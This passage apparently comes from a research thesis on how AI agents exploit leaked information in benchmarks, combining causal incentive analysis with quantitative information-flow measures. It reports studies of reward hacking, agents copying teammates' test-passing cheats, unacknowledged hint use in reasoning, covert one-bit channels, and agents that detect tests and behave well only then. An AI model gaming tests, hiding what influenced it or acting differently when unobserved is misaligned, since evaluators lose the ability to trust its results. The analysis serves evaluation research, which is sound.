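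Averaged over all hint types, the influence rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The most effective hint was the supposedly stolen answer key, which changed the answer in 3,232 of 5,976 runs (54%). The same wrong answers presented as question metadata did so in 1,531 runs (26%). Part of this difference may be obedience, because the stolen-key hint also included an instruction to use the information. The experiment compares runs with a hint to runs without one, so it changes the channel's presence as well as its contents. But a hint's presence alone would hardly explain why so many answers moved to one randomly chosen wrong option.

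The models' explanations did not always reveal what had influenced them. A judge model found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the influenced cases, so an evaluator trying to separate copiers from checkers by reading that reasoning would have found no sign of the hint in the other 30% or so.

Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment is close to the overdetermined case. They asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages, then added a sentence saying that somebody had chosen a particular wrong option. Their main measure counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without the sentence. On those questions, removing a true hint would not have lowered the score, because the model was already right without one. But the models switched to the wrong option 41.1% of the time when the sentence attributed it to a subject expert, and 12.5% of the time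 when the sentence attributed it to most people who had seen the question.

Some of the original correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, which are easy to abandon. The study also does not report how often an irrelevant sentence led a model to switch to the same wrong option, so there is no baseline for small rates such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.3% when the source was another AI. This matters less for the expert hints because their effect was so large. Overall accuracy was 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence, 30.0% when the expert was wrong and 84.9% when the expert was right. Since the correct hint raised accuracy by 35 points and the wrong one lowered it by only about 20, the damage from a planted answer can understate the benefit of a real leak.

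An average score can completely hide the effect of a hint. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that when search agents received a wrong hint, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 29% to 26%, but Nemotron's rose from 13% to 19%, even though Nemotron gave the hinted wrong answer 18 points more often. An evaluator who looked only at Nemotron's score would have missed its reliance on the hint. Evaluators should therefore record which answers changed as well as the score.

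When an agent's product is a program, the evaluator can apply the replacement test to the program itself. Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, studied tasks in which the data given to the agent determine the exact solution of an equation, so the agent could write a program that returned this solution without solving the equation. They traced how each passing program computed its output and reran the unclear ones on changed data. An agent based on GPT-5.2 passed 80% of 1,450 runs, but about a tenth of those passes used the shortcut. Counting only the passes that solved the equation reversed the ranking of two prompts. When the prompt forbade the shortcut, every passing program solved the equation.

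### Changing only a label

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied the contents of a channel more finely, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Many agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

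Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In one experiment with live teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison doesn't establish that seeing the cheat caused the difference, since harder problems might lead all agents to cheat more. Vaid therefore ran further experiments with planted records that contained a real agent's cheat, changing one feature at a time.

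In one of these, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents read a single line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. The code was the same in both conditions, so the agents were responding to its approval as well as to the method it demonstrated. In another experiment, with 84 agents in each condition, 81 cheated with the full record, 74 without the labels, and 68 without the sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. That sentence increased cheating even when there was no cheat to copy, as 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading it, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without it.

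Approval does not explain all of the cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat a cheat in the record both as permission and as a working method. An evaluator who replaced the whole record would measure the two effects together.

In these experiments, the record was a permitted channel, and the designer expected it to affect the agents' work. The rules prohibited a way of passing the test, so the experiments do not show agents exploiting a forbidden channel as in the repository example. They do show that an evaluator cannot always detect influence by looking for copied text. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, and the influence of the examples was visible only in how often agents cheated.

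The effect also depended on the model. Vaid used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, for most of the experiments. In all 84 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not cheat. Its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, and a different record might have had a different effect.

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning in a simulated world that showed them a measure of their own gain, such as a balance or a score. The models learned to chase the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, which Che and Wu call "reward-channel addiction". When the researchers rewrote the display, the models followed it. One model, trained only on harmless money tasks, abandoned a safe action when the display offered a payoff for an unsafe one. It returned to the safe action, which it otherwise always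 took, when the researchers hid the display. The replacement and removal tests agree here, presumably because nothing else in the task favoured the unsafe action.

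## Incentives to use information and to control the reward

The replacement test shows what one trained agent does with a leaked fix. Before training any agent, a designer may also want to know whether a task rewards agents for using the leak. Causal influence diagrams help to answer that from the structure of the task. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses them to find "which information and influence points need extra protection". Its examples are a job applicant's ethnicity, which a classifier should not use, and a learning agent's reward mechanism, which the agent should not take over.

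A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Chance nodes stand for facts about the environment, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what the agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which represents something the agent can observe when it decides (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

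In the repository example, the right fix F, the bug report R and the history H are chance nodes, the submission A is the decision, and the grade U is the utility. Arrows run from F to R and H, because the right fix affects what the report names and determines what the history contains. Information links run from R and H to A. Arrows run from A and F to U, because the grader compares the submission with the right fix. No arrow runs from A to R or H, because both exist before the agent submits.

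A structural causal influence model adds numbers to the diagram. Every variable except the decision becomes a function of its own random noise and the variables with arrows into it. The policy is the missing function for the decision.

### The value of an observation

*Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the concepts that most later work uses, and Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, extends them from single variables to sets. An observation is material if the best achievable expected score falls when the agent can no longer make it. Let V\*(M) be the highest expected score that any policy achieves in model M, and let M₋H be the same model without the link from H to A. The history is material if

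V\*(M₋H) < V\*(M).

In the repository example the two values are 0.7 and 1, so the history is material. The value of information is the difference between them, here 0.3. To calculate it for something the agent cannot yet observe, the analyst adds a link instead of removing one. In Carey's example, a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Seeing the coin first raises the player's best expected score from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5.

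The bug report, by contrast, is immaterial while the history is open. The history always shows the right fix, so an optimal agent loses nothing without the report. If the designer closed the history, the report would be worth 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. A leak can therefore make the permitted channel worthless to an optimal agent.

The diagram alone can sometimes rule out materiality by showing that an observation W is non-requisite, meaning that W is independent of the utility once the agent knows its own decision and everything else it observes. To check this, the analyst examines every path between W and the utility nodes that the decision can affect, ignoring the direction of the arrows. In a chain X → Y → Z or a fork X ← Y → Z, information passes between X and Z unless Y is known. Where two arrows meet, as in X → Y ← Z, information passes only if Y, or something that Y affects, is known. If every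 path is blocked at some point, W is non-requisite.

The path H ← F → U is open because the agent does not observe F, so the history is requisite. If the agent also received an automatic summary of the bug report, that summary would be non-requisite whatever the probabilities were. Every path from the summary to the grade would run through the report, which the agent already observes, or through the agent's own decision.

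This criterion works because an observation that adds no information about the utility cannot change which decision is best, so the agent can ignore it without lowering its expected utility. The converse is harder to prove because a variable might affect how the score varies without affecting the best achievable average. *Agent Incentives* established that for every requisite observation, some model with the same diagram makes it material, though other models with that diagram may not. A diagram can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but otherwise shows only that one is possible. For example, the bug report is requisite for the same reason as the history, but it is immaterial with the numbers given here.

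### Responding and controlling

A variable can have positive value of information without affecting what an agent does. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are beyond repair. The pilot would gain from knowing the plane's altitude but cannot respond to it.

A policy responds to X if some change to X, with random noise held fixed, would change the decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In the repository example, the only optimal policy is to submit the fix found in the history, so the history has a response incentive and the report does not. The agent never observes the right fix, F, directly, but F also has a response incentive because changing it would change the history and therefore the submission.

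The analyst tests for a possible response incentive by deleting the information links from all non-requisite observations and checking whether a directed path still leads from X to the decision. Carey illustrates this with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In his hypothetical diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects their education and later grade. Gender does not affect the grade. A predictor could discriminate by either race or gender, but only race can have a response incentive, through the school. Removing the school from the predictor's inputs removes that incentive.

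The test works because some optimal policy ignores non-requisite observations. Under that policy, X can influence the decision only by affecting a requisite observation. If no path leads from X to a requisite observation, that policy does not respond to X.

Instrumental control incentives concern influence in the other direction, from the agent to its environment. Let U(X_d) be the utility if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, the expected values of U(X_d) and U differ in some situation the agent might face, for some d. Informally, the decision affects the score partly through X.

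The graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive on X is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, the decision cannot affect utility through X. If the path exists, an analyst can construct a model in which each node on it copies the node before it, so that the decision's whole effect on utility passes through X. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who would like to control the weather for the sake of his lawn. None of his decisions affects the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive over it.

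The history in the repository example has no control incentive for the same reason. But in the Lean run, the agent's submission affected the checker, which affected the verdict, so the checker lies on a path from decision to reward. *MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to multi-step reward hacks.

### Incentives and interference

"Responding" is close to what security researchers call interference. If a policy has interference from the history, then for some bug report, two different histories lead to different submissions. At least one of these must differ from what the agent submits with the real history, so changing the real history can change the decision. For a deterministic policy that makes a single decision, with the report held fixed, responding to the history is therefore the same as violating noninterference from the history.

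The incentive concepts can then be restated in security terms. A response incentive on the history means that every optimal policy allows interference from the history. Materiality means that requiring noninterference lowers the best achievable score.

This mapping is new, but work on fairness has closely related results for both parts. A decision is counterfactually fair if changing a person's protected attribute, such as race, along with everything the attribute affects, would not change the decision. Teuber and Beckert (2023) prove in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that a yes-or-no decision is counterfactually fair exactly when the attribute does not interfere with it. Their analysis treats the causal model and the decision program as one program. Carey proves that a protected attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually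 unfair. The mapping replaces the protected attribute with the history.

The match is less simple for randomized policies. Suppose an agent numbers the four fixes, starts at the one in the history, and moves forward zero to three places, chosen uniformly at random, wrapping from the fourth fix back to the first. For any given random number, changing the fix in the history changes the submission, so the policy responds to the history. But each fix is submitted with probability 1/4 whatever the history contains, so the policy also satisfies probabilistic noninterference. This resembles perfect encryption, and the policy scores no better than blind guessing.

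The analysis also depends on which variables the analyst holds fixed. If whoever wrote the bug report had read the history first, an arrow would run from H to R. An honest agent that never opened the history would then still respond to the history through the report. Noninterference, as defined for the repository example, does not count this route because it compares runs with the same report.

Teuber and Beckert describe a similar choice for a lender whose program uses only a credit score. In their hypothetical model, age affects where people live, which affects the score, so the program is counterfactually unfair. If the lender treats place of residence as a legitimate consideration and the analyst holds it fixed, the same program is fair.

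The German government's wage-tax program resembles the idle reader. It takes a person's religion as an input because it also computes church tax, but Teuber and Beckert proved that religion never affected the wage tax in the versions from 2015 to 2023. In another example, gender affects the engine power of the car a person drives but not the risk of an accident. An insurance rule based only on engine power is unfair, but also using gender can make it fair by correcting for the difference.

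### When the two accounts disagree

The incentives in the repository example depend on details that its diagram doesn't show. They change if the bug report is always right rather than usually right, or if the designer replaces the history with a randomly chosen fix in half of the tasks without telling the agent which ones.

| | Report right 70% of the time | Report always right | Report right 70% of the time, history replaced in half of tasks |
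|---|---|---|---|
| Best score with the history | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Best score without the history | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Value of information of the history | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Response incentive on the history | Yes | No | No |
| Copier's score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Interference in the copier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the report is always right, the honest solver and the copier are both optimal, so there is no response incentive on the history even though the copier depends on it. The absence of a response incentive therefore does not rule out copying.

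The report has no response incentive here either, since the copier ignores it. But losing both channels would reduce the best score to 0.25. Carey's extension to sets of variables covers this, because every optimal policy responds to the report, the history, or both. The reward gives the agent a reason to find the right fix but no reason to prefer one source over the other. The sources never disagree, so what the agent would do if they did has no effect on its score.

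The incentive to copy may return if thinking lowers the agent's reward. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) presents models that can include such penalties and limits on memory. Suppose working out the fix from an always-correct report lowers the reward by 0.1, while copying from the history doesn't lower it. The copier then receives 1.0 and the honest solver 0.9, so the history is material again. A penalty on long reasoning or slow runs could have this effect in training, even in a task whose permitted information is sufficient.

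An incentive can also exist without affecting a particular agent. Carey and colleagues call incentive analysis an imperfect way to predict behaviour and note that it assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. The two Qwen models on SWE-Bench-Pro, for example, gained far more from the leaked history once the prompt pointed them to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes building explicit incentives into personal assistants, makes the related point that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour if it never enters the agent's decision problem.

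Agents can even do the opposite of what their incentives favour. The hints in Young's experiment were always wrong, so the models would have done best to rule out the hinted answer, yet they often switched to it. They had presumably learned from data in which statements about the right answer were usually true. Their behaviour therefore came from an earlier process with different rewards, and a causal influence diagram of the test would describe the wrong incentives.

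### Which system has the incentive

Deciding which system to call the agent is part of the analysis. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would go left instead.

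To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node, called a mechanism node, that determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mouse's mechanism node is its decision rule. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism node to the mouse's means the mouse would adopt a different rule if the cheese were usually elsewhere. Researchers can look for such arrows by changing one mechanism, letting the system adapt, and checking which other mechanisms change.

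By this definition, a trained policy is generally not an agent, because its rule no longer changes. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. Language models fit this division imperfectly, because they can change their behaviour without further training. In Vaid's experiments, models cheated less after reading that an audit had penalised a teammate's cheating.

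Kenton and colleagues also distinguish changes made before a policy is chosen from changes made afterwards. The replacement test makes its change afterwards, when the copier can no longer adapt. A response incentive concerns which policies would be optimal for a task, and so which policies successful training on that task would produce. If a designer replaced the history at random in a share s of the training tasks, the history would contain the right fix with probability 1 − 0.75s. An optimal agent would trust the history over a conflicting report only if that probability exceeded 0.7, so the response incentive would vanish once s passed 40%, although a copier already trained on the original tasks would keep copying.

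It may also be unclear which part of a system makes the decision. Ward and colleagues consider a network trained on human feedback. If people rewarded different behaviour, training would change the network's internals (its weights and activations), but not how they determine its behaviour. In a diagram that includes both the internals and the behaviour, the internals are therefore the decision node. If people also use an interpretability tool to decide on their feedback, the network can have an incentive to make its internals misleading.

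The criteria above apply to one decision, but a coding agent makes many in one run. Carey reports that a complete criterion for materiality exists when an agent remembers all its earlier observations and decisions, but not for every diagram in which it forgets some of them. There may therefore be no complete criterion for agents that discard old text from their context. Tasks with several agents need further extensions. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) combines causal models with game theory and adds a version for when the causal structure itself is uncertain.

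### Forbidding one route and allowing another

Sometimes a designer wants an agent to pursue a goal, but not by a particular route. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes changing the agent's objective to reward an action only for effects that do not pass through a "delicate" part of the environment. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it.

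The designer picks a default action, estimates the value Z that the delicate part would have had under it, and scores the agent's actual action as if the delicate part had value Z. To estimate Z, the designer might simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assume it keeps its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's actual action, or the control incentive will return.

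In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective that fixes the person's position on the path, the short way is worth nothing, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

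Experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs, except for effects within a single time step. The designer would have to know what happened when the agent acted and what would have happened to the delicate part in the same run if the agent had not acted. A simulator can supply both, but without one the designer needs further assumptions.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence something does not remove all of its influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system, treating users' preferences as the delicate part. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*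 with a related warning that an agent may systematically influence something correlated with its reward even when the agent has no incentive to control it. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful.

Penalising the agent for any change would address these side effects, but Ward and colleagues note that a recommender that loses reward whenever its users' preferences depart from a baseline has an incentive to stop them from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives the recommender no incentive either to change their preferences or to preserve them.

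The original method would not stop the copier in the repository example, because the submission has no effect on the history and so there is no control incentive to remove. But a designer could adapt the method by substituting a value for the history instead of for something the agent affects. The agent would be rewarded for what it would have submitted if the history had contained a randomly chosen fix, with the bug and the report unchanged. Copying would then earn 0.25 on average, and following the report would earn 0.7. This closes the route from the right fix through the history to the submission but leaves the route through the report open.

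## How much a leak is worth

An agent either satisfies noninterference or violates it. One that copies its fix from the project history in every task violates it, and so does one that is influenced by the history once in a thousand tasks. Security researchers had the same difficulty with ordinary software. A login screen has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection reveals that the guess was not the password. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) note in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* that early research aimed for noninterference, but that researchers now accept some leakage as unavoidable in practice and try to measure and minimise it.

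Quantitative information flow is the study of how much information a system leaks. An observer starts with a prior π, which gives each possible secret x a probability π(x). The observer then sees the system's output y, which has probability C(x, y) when the secret is x. Leakage is how much seeing y improves the observer's position, and the measures below differ in how they define improvement.

In the repository example, the observer is the agent, the secret is the right fix, and the output is what the agent reads in the history. The secret was previously the content of the history, but it changes here because the question is now what an agent could gain from the history, not whether it drew on it. The agent has read the bug report, so its prior gives probability 0.7 to the fix the report names and 0.1 to each of the other three.

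### Bits, guesses and gains

Shannon leakage counts bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty of the prior, called its entropy, is

H(π) = −Σ_x π(x) log₂ π(x),

and Shannon leakage is the average amount by which the output lowers it. The history removes all of the uncertainty that remains after the bug report, so it leaks 1.36 bits.

Min-entropy leakage assumes an attacker who can make only one guess. The best guess is the most probable secret, so the chance of success, called the vulnerability, is max_x π(x). Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the output raises this chance. The history raises it from 0.7 to 1, so it leaks log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.51 bits.

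One bit of min-entropy leakage therefore means the chance of success has doubled. If the agent had no bug report, learning which pair of fixes contained the right one would raise its chance from 0.25 to 0.5. Learning which of the pair was right would then raise it to 1. Each step leaks one bit by either measure, but the second adds twice as much to the agent's expected score.

An attacker may also profit from a guess that is only close to the secret or right about part of it. To allow for this, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value of making guess w when the secret is x, and a "guess" can be any action. Without the output, the attacker's best expected gain is the prior g-vulnerability:

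V_g(π) = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x).

With the output, it is the posterior g-vulnerability:

V_g(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x).

The important difference is where the maximum is taken. The attacker has to settle on one guess in the first formula but can choose the best guess for each output in the second. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) defines multiplicative g-leakage as the posterior divided by the prior, and additive g-leakage as the posterior minus the prior. If a right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess 0, the logarithm of the multiplicative g-leakage is the min-entropy leakage.

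### Leakage as the value of information

Suppose the guess is the agent's submission and the gain is the grader's reward. The prior g-vulnerability is then the best expected score any policy can achieve without the history, and the posterior g-vulnerability is the best expected score with it. The difference between them is the additive g-leakage, which, with this choice of guess and gain, equals the value of information as defined on causal influence diagrams.

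The works on g-leakage discussed here don't state this identity, but it follows directly from the definitions, and several of them come close to it. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) equates one-guess vulnerability with one minus the Bayes risk of decision theory, which is the lowest error rate any decision rule can achieve. *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* (2026) gives the attacker a rule that turns each output into an action, which is the same thing as a policy.

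The table compares the history with four weaker leaks. In every row, the agent also has the bug report and can submit one fix.

| What the leak reveals | Shannon leakage (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Best expected score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right fix (the history) | 1.36 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Whether the bug report is right | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| The right fix, but only in a random half of tasks | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
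| Whether one particular fix that the report doesn't name is right | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| One wrong fix that the report doesn't name | 0.18 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

An agent that learns whether the report is right is in the same position as the earlier agent that could test the report's fix before submitting, so its expected score is 0.8. This signal carries about two thirds as many bits as the history but is worth only a third as much. A history available in half of tasks carries fewer bits than this signal but is worth more. A signal that rules out a wrong fix carries some information but is worth nothing, because the report's fix remains the best choice.

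Min-entropy leakage puts these five leaks in the right order because this grader rewards the agent exactly as the definition rewards the attacker. With a different grader, it may not. Kawamoto and colleagues describe a gain function for an attacker who can make k guesses. If the agent can submit two fixes together and needs only one of them to be right, the bug report alone gives it a success rate of 0.8, and ruling out a wrong fix raises this to 0.85. With three submissions, the bug report gives 0.9. Knowing whether the report is right then guarantees success, so this signal is worth as much as the whole history. (If the agent saw a score after each submission, the scores would be a further source of information.)

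Penalties change the values more. Suppose the grader deducts 3 points for a wrong fix and lets the agent decline the task for 0. With the bug report alone, submitting would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the agent declines. If it learns whether the report is right, it can submit only when it is sure, so the signal is worth 0.7. The history available in half of tasks is now worth only 0.5, which reverses the order in the table.

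Some comparisons hold for every grader. Slides by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, *An Axiomatic Approach to Quantitative Information Flow*, state that one leak is at least as valuable as another for all gain functions and all priors exactly when processing the output of the first can produce the second. An agent with the history and the bug report can work out whether the report is right, so the history can never be worth less than the signal. But the signal and the half-available history can't be derived from each other, so which is worth more depends on the grader.

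These values depend on the task and the leak, so they are the same for every agent. The history leak is worth 0.30 even when the agent is an honest solver that never opens the history. The copier's reliance on the history is 0.75, which is more than the leak is worth.

For a real benchmark, nobody can calculate the best possible score. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* addresses a similar problem by estimating posterior g-vulnerability from samples of a system's behaviour. A benchmark's maintainers could run many agents with the history open and take the highest average score as a lower limit on the best possible score. The 6.87-point fall that Gupta and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.6 is the difference between two scores of one agent, and the leak could be worth more or less to an optimal agent.

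### Leakage in a single run

These measures all average over many runs, but the thesis is about classifying individual successes. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) studies leakage in a single run, which might be needed to decide whether a monitor should stop that run. The traditional approach takes the attacker's uncertainty before the output and subtracts the uncertainty after it, and the result can be negative.

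In one of their examples, a secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. The program's output rules out 00. The attacker now knows that the first digit is 1, but the remaining uncertainty has risen from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. The repository example has the same problem. When the agent learns from a signal that the bug report is wrong, its chance of success falls from 0.7 to 1/3, even though the signal has helped it.

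Soares and colleagues explain that the traditional definition uses one probability distribution both to choose the attacker's action and to judge how good it is. They separate these two uses. In the repository example, this means judging the agent's old and new choices by what is known after the signal. If the signal indicates that the report is wrong, the old choice has no chance of success and the new one has a chance of 1/3, so the gain is 1/3. If the signal indicates that the report is right, the choice stays the same and the gain is zero. The average gain is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, which matches the table.

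The history similarly gains the agent a full point when the bug report is wrong, but nothing when the report is right, because the report's fix would have succeeded anyway. An evaluator who knows the right fix can therefore say how much the history was worth in a given run. That value doesn't show whether the agent used the history, since the copier copies in both kinds of task.

### Small leaks and large harms

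A gain function can also describe damage. Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016), in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, argue that attackers usually want information for what it lets them do, and that a leak is significant only if it helps them build a damaging strategy. They trace the idea to the concept of the value of information in decision theory.

Their main example is a bank that lets customers change their account settings by phone if they can give their mother's maiden name, among other details. If a customer mentions this name on her blog, a reader could use it to take over her account. If she mentions her grandmother's maiden name instead, the post is probably harmless, unless her mother also uses phone banking. Both posts violate noninterference, and the names themselves don't show which post is dangerous.

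Jamroga and Tabatabaei call a system effectively secure if the attacker has no strategy that is guaranteed to defeat the system's goal. They consider a leak responsible for an attack if the attacker can guarantee success in the real system but not in an idealised version, where the attacker can take the same actions but sees less. The idealised version merges the attacker's observations just enough to restore noninterference, and they prove that there is always exactly one way to do this.

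Under this criterion, a leak is significant only if it guarantees success. In the repository example, the history would count as a significant leak because it makes success certain, but a signal that raised the success rate from 0.7 to 0.8 would not. Additive g-leakage would count that 0.1 increase.

Lampson suggested reducing the capacity of any covert channel that cannot be removed. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a smaller capacity may not limit the harm. It uses Lampson's example of a program that hides a customer's private data in the bill it sends to its owner. A customer who can check only that the bill looks plausible is guaranteed only a limit on how many bits each bill can carry.

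Unlike an ordinary program, a strategic one can choose which part of the data to leak. It can pick the most damaging fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and convey it in one bit. The program and the owner may not need to agree in advance on what the bit means. If their shared knowledge makes one question stand out to both, they can settle on that question, called a Schelling point, without communicating.

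Classical theory already allows the program to use any code it likes, so this could seem to be mere compression. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the limit on bits still holds. His objection is to the inference from few bits to little harm, which he thinks is justified only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out a harmful fact.
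- The remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The third condition is often easy to meet when the harm depends on many details of a record, but not when it depends on one yes-or-no fact. It also seems too weak as stated. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. A channel that sends one binary digit and flips it 11% of the time has a capacity of only 0.5 bits, but its receiver still gets the right answer 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt more strictly requires the channel to carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

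Most benchmark leaks have no strategic sender. For example, developers who record a bug fix in a project's history aren't trying to help an agent cheat. But suppose a helper model has read the history and can send the agent only a very limited signal. It could signal whether the fix named in the report is right, which takes 0.88 bits, or whether the first other fix on the list is right, which takes 0.47 bits and is worth just as much. For the second signal, both models would need to have the same fix in mind, and they might both adopt "the first on the list" as a convention.

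If no gain is negative, a message with n possible values can multiply the best expected gain by at most n, so a message with two possible values can at most double it. The bound follows from replacing every C(x, y) in the formula for posterior g-vulnerability with 1, its largest possible value. Each of the n terms in the sum over y then equals the prior g-vulnerability, so the posterior is at most n times the prior.

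The limit doesn't hold when mistakes are penalized. In the example with a 3-point penalty, a yes-or-no signal raised the agent's expected score from 0 to 0.7, whereas a limit set as a multiple of the original score would have kept it at 0. One bit is therefore most dangerous when an attacker has a harmful action available but would lose too much by taking it at the wrong time.

### Whether the agent is in a test

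An AI system that would misbehave if nobody were checking is in this position. Evaluators want behaviour in tests to predict behaviour in real use, but it may not if the system can tell the two apart. The secret is therefore a single yes-or-no fact, whether the system is being tested, and any cue that reveals it, such as a line in the prompt or an implausible file name, is a forbidden channel.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point by taking a shortcut in real use but loses 10 points by taking it in a test, where somebody will notice, and half of all runs are tests. Without a cue to whether a run is a test, the agent would lose 4.5 points per run on average by taking the shortcut, so it never does. With a perfect cue, it takes the shortcut only in real use, gaining an average of 0.5 points per run while behaving well in every test. An unreliable cue helps the agent only if it is right more than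 10/11 of the time, or about 91%.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a bound on how far behaviour can diverge. Let I be the mutual information, which is the Shannon leakage, between everything the agent observes and whether it is in a test. If the loss from any action is between 0 and B, then

difference in expected loss between tests and real use ≤ B × √(2I),

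where I is in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). The proof has three steps. The agent's action cannot carry more information about the test than its observations do. The information in the action limits how much the probabilities of actions can differ between tests and real use. And that difference, multiplied by B, limits the difference in expected loss.

Because of the square root, even a tiny leak allows a noticeable difference. A cue that is right only 56% of the time carries about 0.01 bits, for which the bound is 12% of B. An agent that always follows the cue comes close to this limit, because it misbehaves in 56% of real uses and 44% of tests. A cue carrying a full bit gives a bound of 1.18 × B, which rules out nothing.

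The bound needs two assumptions that its statement leaves out. Santos-Grueiro allows the loss from an action to depend on whether it happens in a test, but the proof works only if the loss is the same in tests and real use. The bound also requires tests and real use to be equally likely. If one run in a thousand were a test, a perfect cue would carry only about 0.011 bits on average. The formula would then limit the difference to 13% of B, even though an agent could use the cue to behave completely differently in tests.

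Santos-Grueiro also tries to train models to ignore such cues. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict which setting the model is in from the model's internal activations just before it answers. Training then adjusts the model to perform its task well while making the probe fail. A parameter called the pressure controls how much the probe's failure counts. Santos-Grueiro raised the pressure gradually to see when the behaviour changed, then retrained the models from the start at fixed levels.

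The three case studies use simple stand-ins for the difference between a test and real use. In the first, the prompt describes the user as either a scientist or a flat-earther, and the bad behaviour is agreeing with the flat-earther's false claim. In the second, the prompt gives the year as 2025 or 2026, and the model writes insecure code in only one of those years. In the third, the model reveals a memorised secret when a debug mode is on. Santos-Grueiro tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

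| Cue | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Type of user | The probe failed first, and the behaviour stopped only near the highest pressure | The behaviour stopped while the probe still worked, then returned at higher pressure |
| Year | No effect on either | The behaviour stopped at medium pressure while the probe still worked, then returned |
| Debug mode | The probe failed and the behaviour stopped at about the same pressure | The behaviour stopped, returned and stopped again, without a clear failure of the probe |

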